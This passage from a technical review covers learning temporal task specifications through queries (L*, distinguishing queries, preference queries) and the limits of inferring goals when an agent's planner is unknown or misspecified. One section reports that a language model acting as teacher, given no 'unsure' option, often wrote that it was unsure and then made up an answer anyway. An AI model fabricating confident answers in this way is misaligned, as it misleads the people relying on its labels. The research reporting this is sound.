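The second proposal treats water like lava because going straight to yellow fails after either one. The counterexample makes the algorithm add the column "brown, yellow", which succeeds after blue but not after red. The final table contains answers to 73 different membership queries.

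### How many questions it takes

Let *n* be the number of states in the smallest automaton for the goal and *m* the length of the longest counterexample. The table can never have more than *n* distinct rows, because each one stands for a different state. Every proposal has at least one more state than the one before, so at most *n* − 1 proposals are wrong. With |Σ| possible events, Reid and Cao bound the number of cells by

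(|Σ| + 1) × (*n* + *m*(*n* − 1)) × *n*.

For the run above this gives 260. The lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* present a variant that uses binary search to find the point where a counterexample reveals a missing state, instead of adding every beginning of the counterexample. It needs at most *n*²(|Σ| + 1) + *n* log₂ *m* membership queries, which is about 86 for the robot. With ten states, ten events and counterexamples of up to 20 steps, the limit is about 1,140, although there are 10^100 ways to fill in the transition table.

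Finding the smallest automaton for a fixed set of labelled traces is still NP-hard. Such a set usually leaves most of the observation table blank, and the hard part is filling in the blanks with as few distinct rows as possible. L* instead obtains the missing entries through queries. A fixed set can be just as useful if it contains the right traces, as in Wu and colleagues' result for reward machines.

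The bound requires counterexamples. Suppose the goal is to enter a secret code of 20 binary digits. An automaton with 22 states can check it, but each membership query about a wrong code rules out only that code. Angluin proves that without counterexamples, any algorithm needs 2^20 − 1 questions (about a million) in the worst case, even if the teacher will say whether a proposed automaton is right.

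### Replacing the equivalence query

Often nobody can answer equivalence queries, and Angluin doubted that even a domain expert would answer them correctly. She replaces each query with a test that draws random traces, has the teacher label them, and compares the labels with the proposal's. The first disagreement serves as the counterexample. If there is none, the algorithm accepts the proposal.

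The result is probably approximately correct rather than exact. Suppose the observer wants at most a 5% chance of accepting an automaton that misclassifies more than 5% of traces. Then 74 tests are enough for the first proposal, 88 for the second and 102 for the third. The number rises to keep the total risk across proposals below 5%. For the robot, this could add 264 questions to the original 73.

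Random tests also miss rare but important traces. In the secret-code example, the proposal "every code fails" is wrong about only one code in a million, so it would almost certainly pass.

### Asking where two formulas disagree

Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, avoid equivalence queries by comparing candidate formulas with one another. Their teacher only labels traces and, optionally, answers simple questions in ordinary language. The method works as follows:

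1. Ask the teacher to label a few initial traces.
2. List all LTLf formulas up to a certain size that fit the labels, and take one of the smallest as the hypothesis.
3. Pick another formula from the list as a rival and look for a trace on which it disagrees with the hypothesis.
4. If there is no such trace, the two formulas are equivalent, so drop the rival without asking anything.
5. Otherwise, ask the teacher about the trace. Drop every formula that gives the wrong answer. If this includes the hypothesis, the rival takes its place.
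6. When no remaining rival differs from the hypothesis, allow larger formulas. Stop at the size limit.

To find a distinguishing trace, the program first tries up to 5,000 short ones. If none of them distinguishes the formulas, it builds possible traces one step at a time and works out what each formula still requires of the remaining steps. For example, the trace "plain, brown" satisfies "eventually brown" but not "blue until brown". After the plain square, "blue until brown" can no longer be satisfied, but a later brown square would still satisfy "eventually brown". In the worst case this search is doubly exponential, but it stops at the first distinguishing trace it finds.

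Each answer removes either the hypothesis or the rival, and often many other formulas too. Roy and Huang prove that if the goal is within the size limit, the method finds an equivalent formula. The guaranteed number of questions after the initial traces is one less than the number of non-equivalent formulas in the class. This can be very large, as the secret-code example would suggest, but the tests needed far fewer. Roy and Huang used 20 formulas over three propositions, with five runs each, and started every run with ten random traces:

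| Size of goal | Labels, including initial traces | Formulas generated | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.6 | 200 | 0.01 s |
| 3 | 11.4 | 1,000 | 0.01 s |
| 5 | 15.7 | 55,800 | 0.10 s |
| 6 | 18.6 | 536,000 | 1.07 s |
| 7 | 20.9 | 3.9 million | 7.94 s |

All 100 runs found the goal, using 16.2 labels on average. The number of labels the teacher must give grows slowly with the size of the goal, but the computation grows exponentially. The program was given the size of each goal to within one symbol. Raising the limit to nine symbols meant listing 31.4 million formulas, which took 70 seconds and 3.4 GB of memory. The robot's formula has size 12 by Roy and Huang's count. If each extra symbol multiplies the list by about seven, a limit of 12 would require roughly ten billion formulas and a terabyte of memory. A version that used a SAT solver instead of a list needed less memory but took 22.4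 seconds on the size-7 goals, compared with 8.8 seconds for the list when measured the same way.

Checking every rival was important. When the program compared the hypothesis with only three rivals per round, it found the goal in 64 to 100 of 100 runs, depending on the order of the rivals. It did worst when it started with the rivals most similar to the hypothesis, because these were often the same formula written differently. Checking only three rivals saved at most 2.5 questions on average.

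### Traces that cannot happen

Of the 73 questions in the L* run for the robot's task, 38 are about traces that continue after the robot reaches yellow, where every actual trace ends. A teacher may have no opinion about such traces. Roy and Huang therefore let the observer supply a model of the environment as a finite set of states and moves, and the program searches only for distinguishing traces that the environment can produce.

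They tested this on 16 goals in four standard environments: an office, a taxi and two rooms with a locked door. All 80 runs succeeded, with an average of 2.5 questions beyond the initial traces, compared with 6.2 when any trace was possible. One reason is that more formulas are equivalent when fewer traces are possible, so the program could drop about 310 equivalent rivals per run without asking a question, up from about 14.

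A formula counts as correct here if it agrees with the goal on every possible trace in that environment. In the taxi world, "deliver the passenger" and "pick up the passenger, then deliver" are equivalent because delivery always requires a pickup. As with policy-equivalent reward machines, the difference between them could matter if the goal is used in another environment.

Random testing was also much less effective in these environments. Roy and Huang applied it to the wrong formulas that came from comparing only three rivals. When any trace was possible, 60 tests exposed all 44. In the four environments, 60 tests exposed 3 of 135, and 300 tests exposed 21. The formulas that testing missed were wrong on at most an estimated 0.2% of random runs, but the situations where they fail may still matter to the user.

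### Hints in ordinary language

A label does not show why a trace fails, so Roy and Huang also let the program ask for hints. First-level questions cover the type of problem, such as something required that is missing or events in the wrong order. Second-level questions are about the details, and the answer becomes a formula that every successful trace must satisfy.

In one example, a service robot must make a delivery after every pickup before it picks up anything else. The user's hint, that a delivery should follow a pickup, is true but incomplete because it would allow two pickups in a row. With the hint, the program needed 16 labels instead of 20.

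The program can use a hint to decide which rival formulas to compare first, or to search only the formulas that match the hint. With correct first-level hints, restricting the search reduced the average number of labels from 16.2 to 14.6 for arbitrary traces and from 12.5 to 10.5 in the environments, and reduced the number of formulas generated by about a fifth. But with incorrect first-level hints, success fell to 74 of 100 runs for arbitrary traces and 43 of 80 in the environments. Incorrect second-level hints reduced it to 58 of 100 for arbitrary traces. The program widens the search only if no formula that matches the hint fits the labels, so a wrong formula that fits can keep it from reaching the right one. Using hints only to order the rivals saved few labels, but incorrect hints then did no harm.

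In all these tests, a program that knew the target formula answered the questions. Roy and Huang assume that something else, perhaps a language model, translates each detailed hint into a formula, but they do not test this step.

### A language model as the teacher

A person may be willing to describe a task but not to answer dozens of questions about it. In *L*LM*, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues give the description to a language model, which answers the membership queries instead. When they had asked the model for a whole automaton, it produced one with a seemingly random structure. The model did better on single questions, such as whether a robot may visit red and then blue.

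The model reasons in text and then must answer "yes", "no" or "unsure". Without the "unsure" option, the model often wrote that it was unsure and then made up an answer anyway. If it answers "unsure", the learner ignores the question and asks another.

The answers feed into DISS, the search that turns surprising parts of a demonstration into guessed labels. In each round, DISS passes these labels to the learner. The learner finds two small automata that fit the labels, asks the model about a trace on which the automata disagree, and repeats this up to a fixed number of questions. DISS then scores the resulting automaton as usual. If a mistaken answer from the model leads to an automaton that scores badly, later rounds can replace it.

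Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested this on the coloured tiles with two demonstrations and the language model Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct. The description either contained all three rules or left out the drying rule. They varied the sources of information:

| Description | Demonstrations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| none | yes | never matched the true automaton's score within the allowed rounds |
| all three rules | no | not enough to find a good automaton |
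| all three rules | yes | a good automaton after 5 to 15 rounds |
| drying rule missing | yes | only slightly worse than with all three rules |

The second row is surprising because the description states the whole task. In the published record of one exchange, the model often mentions only one rule before it answers. Checking one rule can show that a trace fails, but not that it succeeds. The last row shows that the demonstrations can supply a rule that the user forgot. Many runs found the exact automaton, and others found variants that were barely distinguishable from it using this map and these demonstrations.

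The researchers also tried L* as the learner. It did no better in any condition and much worse when the description was incomplete or the model could not answer "unsure". L* asks many questions whose answers do little to identify the right small automaton, and each one gives the model another chance to give a made-up answer. L* also has no way to skip a question, so the researchers counted "unsure" as "no".

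These results come from one small grid and an early, fairly weak language model. A stronger model might depend less on the demonstrations when the description is complete, but it would still have to guess any rule it omits. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues expect common sense to help with some missing rules, such as avoiding lava, and to mislead the model about counter-intuitive ones.

### Comparing two traces

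A teacher may find it easier to say which of two traces is better than to judge either one alone. In *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries*, Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2023) combine these comparisons with membership queries, which ask the teacher to label a single trace as a success or a failure. They assume the teacher never prefers a failure to a success. Preferring trace A to trace B therefore rules out only one of the four possible pairs of labels, in which A fails and B succeeds. A comparison gives less information than two labels would, but combining the two kinds of question often reduced the number of membership queries.

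*Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) replaces membership queries with comparisons between traces. Its algorithm, REMAP, is a version of L* that fills the observation table with variables instead of membership answers and uses the comparisons to constrain their values. It learns an automaton that sorts traces into ranked classes, which suits goals that an agent can achieve to different degrees. The number of queries is polynomial, but only if the teacher can answer equivalence queries exactly.

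### When the teacher is wrong

Roy and Huang's program permanently drops every formula that disagrees with a label, so one wrong answer removes the true goal. If a teacher mislabels 2% of traces at random, the chance of at least one error is 28% over 16 questions and 77% over the 73 in the L* run. Asking each of the 16 questions three times and taking the majority answer would reduce the 28% to about 2%, but would take 48 answers instead of 16. Repetition does not help if the teacher misunderstands a question and gives the same wrong answer each time. Roy and Huang leave noisy labels and tests with people to future work.

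Misunderstandings are likely because the most informative traces are often strange. In the service-robot example, the simulated user rejects a trace in which the robot picks up an object and delivers it in the same step, because the formula requires delivery at a later step. A real user might accept this trace, since the object did arrive. The program would then discard the target formula after its second question.

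Even a competent teacher needs to see a trace in a form they can judge. In Angluin's example, a doctor can classify X-rays, but the learning system cannot produce a realistic X-ray with exactly the features the question is about. She suggests that questions about whole categories may work better in such cases. Roy and Huang's detailed hints are answers to this kind of question, since each describes a property that all successful traces share.

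## Inferring the goal when the agent's way of planning is also unknown

An observer without a teacher has to infer the goal from behaviour, and methods for doing this rely on assumptions about the agent. For example, Chou and colleagues assume that the demonstrator acts close to optimally. SIPS allows for short-sighted agents, but the observer still knows what kind of search they use. Without such assumptions, the observer has to infer the agent's way of planning along with its goal.

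DISS prefers goals with short descriptions, so one idea is to look for the shortest description of the goal and the planning method together. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that this does not single out the right goal.

### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann define a planner as any function that turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. They assume the observer knows the environment and the agent's policy π perfectly, so watching for longer would add nothing. The observer must find a planner *p* and a reward *R* such that *p*(*R*) = π.

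Suppose a wet robot chooses once between drying off first and going straight to yellow, and it dries off. The observer considers three rewards: drying off is better, going straight is better, or the two are equal. A planner picks one of the two actions for each reward, so there are 2³ = 8 planners and 24 reward-planner pairs. Twelve pairs produce the observed choice, four for each reward. If all 24 were equally likely beforehand, each reward still has a probability of 1/3 afterwards.

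In general, any policy can be explained by any reward, given a suitable planner. This also limits what an assistant can safely do on the agent's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy the assistant follows, there is some reward under which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

### Three degenerate pairs

Some of the pairs that fit are very simple but tell the observer nothing useful about what the agent wants. For the wet robot, they are:

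| Planner | Reward for drying off | Reward for going straight |
|---|---|---|
| greedy: take the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 |
| anti-greedy: take the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 |
| indifferent: dry off whatever the reward is | 0 | 0 |

The same constructions work for any policy. The greedy planner maximises a reward that is 1 for whatever the agent does in each situation and 0 for anything else. The anti-greedy planner minimises the negative of that reward. The indifferent planner contains the whole policy and does not use the reward, like an agent program that predicts actions without using a goal.

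The greedy pair looks sensible when there is only one choice, but absurd once the agent makes mistakes, because it implies that a chess player who overlooks a threat wanted to lose the queen.

All three pairs predict the same behaviour, so the difference matters only when the reward is used for something other than prediction. An assistant that maximised the greedy planner's reward would repeat the agent's mistakes. One that maximised the anti-greedy planner's reward would avoid doing anything the agent does, and one with a reward of 0 would have no reason to prefer any action.

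### Why short descriptions do not exclude them

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity. In a given programming language, *K*(*x*) is the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of *x*. Their argument has three steps:

1. Take the shortest program for any pair (*p*, *R*) that fits the behaviour.
2. Add an instruction to apply *p* to *R*, which turns it into a program for the policy π.
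3. Add a few more instructions to turn π into a degenerate pair, such as "ignore the reward and follow π".

If the added instructions take at most *c* bits, then

*K*(degenerate pair) ≤ *K*(*p*, *R*) + *c*

for every pair that fits. The degenerate pairs are therefore within *c* bits of the shortest one.

A degenerate pair can contain the true pair. Suppose the robot's code consists of a planner and a formula for its task. The indifferent planner can run all of this code, including the formula, even though the reward in the degenerate pair is 0.

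The argument also applies to a goal and its opposite. If (*p*, *R*) fits, so does (−*p*, −*R*), where −*p* flips the sign of the reward it is given and then applies *p*. The two negations cancel, and describing them takes few bits. For a temporal formula φ, the opposite goal is ¬φ, paired with a planner that tries to violate the formula it is given.

Armstrong and Mindermann consider several other measures of simplicity. Counting running time doesn't help, because the indifferent planner is about as fast as the policy. Limiting only the reward's complexity still allows a reward of 0, and limiting only the planner's complexity still allows the greedy planner. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but a combined pair could still meet this requirement by using the greedy pair in some situations and the indifferent pair in the rest, with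 the split chosen to balance the two complexities.

### What the constant leaves open

Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves the probability. If *c* is 20, a degenerate pair could therefore be a million times less probable than the true pair and still satisfy the inequality, so the theorem does not show that the degenerate pairs are more probable than the true one.

The constant also depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes *K* by at most a fixed number of bits, but that number can be arbitrarily large. Someone could design a language in which the one-character program "0" outputs the true pair. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their results to "reasonable" languages, in which operations like applying a planner or negating a reward take few bits. They note that defining a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem.

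The conclusion that simplicity favours the degenerate pairs also depends on a conjecture that any pair people would accept as a reasonable account of a human is well above the minimum complexity. One argument for this conjecture is that human biases are intricate. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

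But the policy already contains the effects of such biases. The conjecture therefore depends on how much extra information it takes to separate what people want from their mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it takes a lot, because judgements about which is which vary between cultures, between individuals and even with the order of questions. They also point out that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule without finding one.

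The conjecture is about humans. If a robot's program applies a standard planner to a short formula, the true pair of planner and formula may be the shortest by a few bits. But the observer could not rely on such a small margin, since another pair might be shorter in a different description language.

### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions. These are assumptions about what agents are likely to want, or about what counts as roughly rational, and the observer cannot learn them from behaviour alone. They argue that people must share some of these assumptions, since people often agree about one another's aims and mistakes.

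Even a weak assumption about the planner can help. Suppose the observer assumes that the wet robot takes the better action whenever one is better. Only two of the eight planners satisfy this assumption, and they differ in what they do when the actions are equal. Both produce the observed behaviour under the reward that favours drying off, but only one does under the reward that treats the actions as equal. The probabilities are now 2/3 for "drying off is better", 1/3 for "equal" and 0 for "going straight is better".

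Researchers have also tried assuming less than a fully specified planner. In 2015, Owain Evans and colleagues inferred people's preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner itself from data, but found significant practical difficulties.

Another option is to look inside the agent. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a full house in a poker game against Bob. Bob can beat her only with four tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he will. The two goals are opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

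If a program made Alice's decision, its code could show whether it used the cards or Bob's behaviour. This assumes that variables with names like "board" and "Bob's behaviour" contain what their names suggest. We would first have to work out what the internal signals represent if the decision came from a human brain.

### Data from several environments

Observing an agent in more environments can help when the observer knows how the agent plans. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a 2021 result by Cao and colleagues that combining data from several environments reduces the number of rewards that fit, for agents that follow the maximum causal entropy model.

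Armstrong and Mindermann's problem remains even if the observer sees the agent in every environment. The indifferent planner can run the robot's real code on whatever map it receives, so its description does not have to grow with the number of maps. The greedy pair's description does not have to grow either, because its reward function can run the same code and reward whatever the code would choose.

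### Goals that an agent is unusually good at achieving

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a criterion that combines the simplicity of a goal with how effectively the agent pursues it. It is part of PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), a plan for an AI that would identify the agents responsible for its existence, work out which are human, and help them achieve their goals. *Finding Goals in the World Model*, a 2022 attempt to simplify the plan, uses the same basic measure. For a utility function *U*, which assigns a value to each outcome, let

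*g*(*U*) = −log₂ P(a random policy does at least as well as the agent's, according to *U*).

If one random policy in eight does at least as well, *g* is 3 bits. The probability of each goal is then

P(*U*) ∝ 2^(−*K*(*U*)) × 2^*g*(*U*),

so each bit of effectiveness makes up for one bit of description.

This removes two of the degenerate explanations. If *U* is constant, every policy does equally well, so *g* is 0. If *U* is the opposite of a goal the agent pursues well, almost every random policy does better than the agent's, so *g* is close to 0.

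The goal "do exactly what this agent does" is harder to exclude. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 choices between two actions, and the shortest description of its policy takes 400 bits. Its true goal takes 50 bits, but it pursues that goal imperfectly. The result depends on what "a random policy" means. In this illustration, the scores are *g* − *K*:

| Goal | *K* | *g*, all policies equally likely | Score | *g*, simpler policies more likely | Score |
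|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| constant | about 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| copy this agent exactly | 400 | 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 0 |
| true goal | 50 | 500 | 450 | 200 | 150 |

If all policies are equally likely, the copying goal wins because a random policy would match all 1,000 of the agent's choices with probability 2^−1000. If simpler policies are more likely, the agent's own policy has a probability of about 2^−400, so the copying goal gets about 400 bits of credit, which its 400-bit description cancels out. The true goal then wins because the credit for how well the agent achieves it exceeds the length of its short description.

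*Finding Goals in the World Model* avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's result by assuming that people tend to be good at achieving what they want. A mistake then lowers *g* a little, while a goal with a special exception for every mistake would have a much longer description. It is still an open question how much weight to give effectiveness relative to simplicity, and the post suggests testing different weights on simple agents.

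The measure can still choose the wrong goal. In a comment on *PreDCA*, a reader imagines two utility functions that differ in whether they give a high value to putting everyone's brain in a vat and making it feel happy. An ordinary person's behaviour serves both about equally well, so the measure picks the simpler one, which may be the one that favours the vats. *Finding Goals in the World Model* warns that a search for effective agents with simple goals might find a chess program or a thermometer before it finds a person. The AI would therefore also need a reliable way to recognise the right human.

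### Which parts a computer can calculate

No algorithm can compute *K*(*U*) for every *U*. A search can find shorter and shorter programs, but it cannot in general confirm that it has found the shortest. The simplicity prior in *Finding Goals in the World Model* is also uncomputable. A reader asked how PreDCA could run on a real computer and was told that the AI would make increasingly informed guesses about such quantities.

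An observer could replace *K* with the number of symbols in a formula or states in an automaton, but the effectiveness *g* would still be hard to calculate. An observer who draws a million random policies can measure *g* only up to about 20 bits, and measuring the 200 bits in the example would take about 10^60 policies.

*Finding Goals in the World Model* reports a working toy example of a bounded version, with very small sets of utility functions, policies and environments. A larger version would need an efficient way to estimate averages over huge sets. It would also have to find the person inside the AI's model of the world, and the post gives no method, even in principle, for doing this in a neural network.

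Kosoy's original version has a theoretical answer to the second problem. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel define a "bridge transform", which takes a hypothesis about the universe and roughly determines which computations are running in it. The AI could then apply the effectiveness measure to each computation. In a review about a year later, a co-author reported little progress on the paper's open problems. The strongest objection was an apparent conflict between human preferences and the theory's monotonicity principle, which roughly means that an agent can never prefer that fewer computations run. But people might well prefer that some experiences never occur.

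### When the agent model is slightly wrong

Most observers avoid these difficulties by assuming a particular planner, but the assumption is never exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analysed which differences between the real and assumed planner still let an observer infer the correct reward. They treated an inferred reward as either right or wrong. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) also measured the size of the error.

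Let *f* be the rule the observer thinks the agent uses to turn rewards into policies, and *h* the rule the agent actually uses. If the true reward is *R*\*, the observer sees the policy *h*(*R*\*) and infers some reward *R* with *f*(*R*) = *h*(*R*\*). The main condition for *f* to be ε-robust is that every such *R* lies within distance ε of *R*\*. The distance is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders.

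A wrong β is harmless by this measure because it changes the scale of the inferred difference between routes but not their ranking. Suppose the robot takes the route through brown 88% of the time. The observer infers that this route is better by 2 if it assumes β is 1, and by 1 if it assumes β is 2.

Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer's value for the discount factor γ is wrong by any amount, the standard models cannot guarantee an error below 0.5, which they consider very large.

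The proof adds γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′, where Φ assigns a number to each state. If γ is the agent's actual discount factor, the discounted additions over a whole path cancel, apart from a term that depends only on the starting state. They therefore don't change the agent's behaviour, so the observer cannot rule out any choice of Φ.

Suppose the observer assumes γ = 0.90 but the real value is 0.91. Let Φ be 1,000 on yellow and 0 elsewhere. The additions then no longer cancel, and they leave (0.90 − 0.91) × 1,000 = −10 every time a step ends on yellow, which outweighs a reward of 1 for getting there. A larger Φ would make the error larger.

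The result is similar if the observer is wrong about how the world responds. Suppose the observer thinks the wind blows the robot off course with probability 1/32. A reward that adds 31 for each slip and subtracts 1 for each successful move averages 0 per move, so the observer cannot rule it out. If the true probability is 1/16, the same reward adds 1 per move on average.

Small errors in the observed policy can matter too. With β = 1, a robot that values one action 0.01 more than another chooses it 50.25% of the time, and a robot with the opposite preference chooses it 49.75% of the time. An observer who estimates these probabilities from 1,000 choices will typically be off by about 1.6 percentage points and could easily infer the wrong ranking. The distance measure doesn't account for the strength of a preference, so this reversal counts as much as the reversal of a strong one.

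These theorems describe the worst case. Skalse and Abate cite 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of the agent led to large errors and more accurate models reduced them. They also suggest that the observer could avoid some of the worst cases by excluding certain rewards in advance, as long as the true reward is not among them. Allowing only short formulas might do this, since a formula that gives a fixed reward for success cannot assign an arbitrary reward to every square. Neither 2024 paper proves this for formulas.

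### Choosing an answer when several rewards fit

Even with a correct model of the agent, more than one reward usually fits its behavior. Skalse and Abate show that, for the standard models, this ambiguity does no harm if the inferred reward is used in the environment where it was learned. The inferred reward may not work in a new environment. The same limit applies to reward machines inferred under a known planner.

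Many methods pick one of the rewards that fit. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, keep all of them and choose the answer with the smallest worst-case error. Suppose we want to know how much better route A is than route B for the agent, and the rewards that fit give answers from −2 to 6. The robust answer is 2, which is wrong by at most 4. An arbitrary choice could give −2, which might be wrong by 8.

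Lazzati and Metelli call the remaining worst-case error, here 4, the "uninformativeness" of the data for that question. An observer who needs an error below 1 would have to collect more data or accept a weaker guarantee. Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, applies this approach to comparing two policies. They prove bounds on the data and iterations it needs, and illustrate it with a small experiment.

This approach can also allow for some errors in the agent model. The observer can keep every reward under which the demonstrator's result is within *t* of the best possible, instead of assuming that the demonstrator is optimal. A larger *t* makes the set more likely to contain the true reward, but also makes the set larger and the answer less precise. If the observer knows nothing about the planner, the set contains every reward. When possible differences between the routes range from −10 to 10, the robust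 answer is then 0, with a possible error of 10, whatever the agent did.

### Which results cover temporal goals

Most of the theory about wrong agent models concerns rewards that depend only on the current step:

| Work | What the goal can depend on | Covers goals with unknown memory |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and Mindermann | state and action, where the state can include the whole history | yes |
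| *Finding Goals in the World Model* | sequences of states in the AI's world model | in principle, but the length of the sequences is undecided |
| Skalse and Abate | state, action and next state | no |
| Lazzati and Metelli | state, action and time step | no |

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also applies to formulas and automata because it depends only on functions and the lengths of programs. Skalse and Abate's theorems would apply to the coloured tiles only if the state already recorded whether the robot is wet. They do not cover cases where an observer adds an unnecessary state to the goal because it wrongly assumes the robot knows the whole map.
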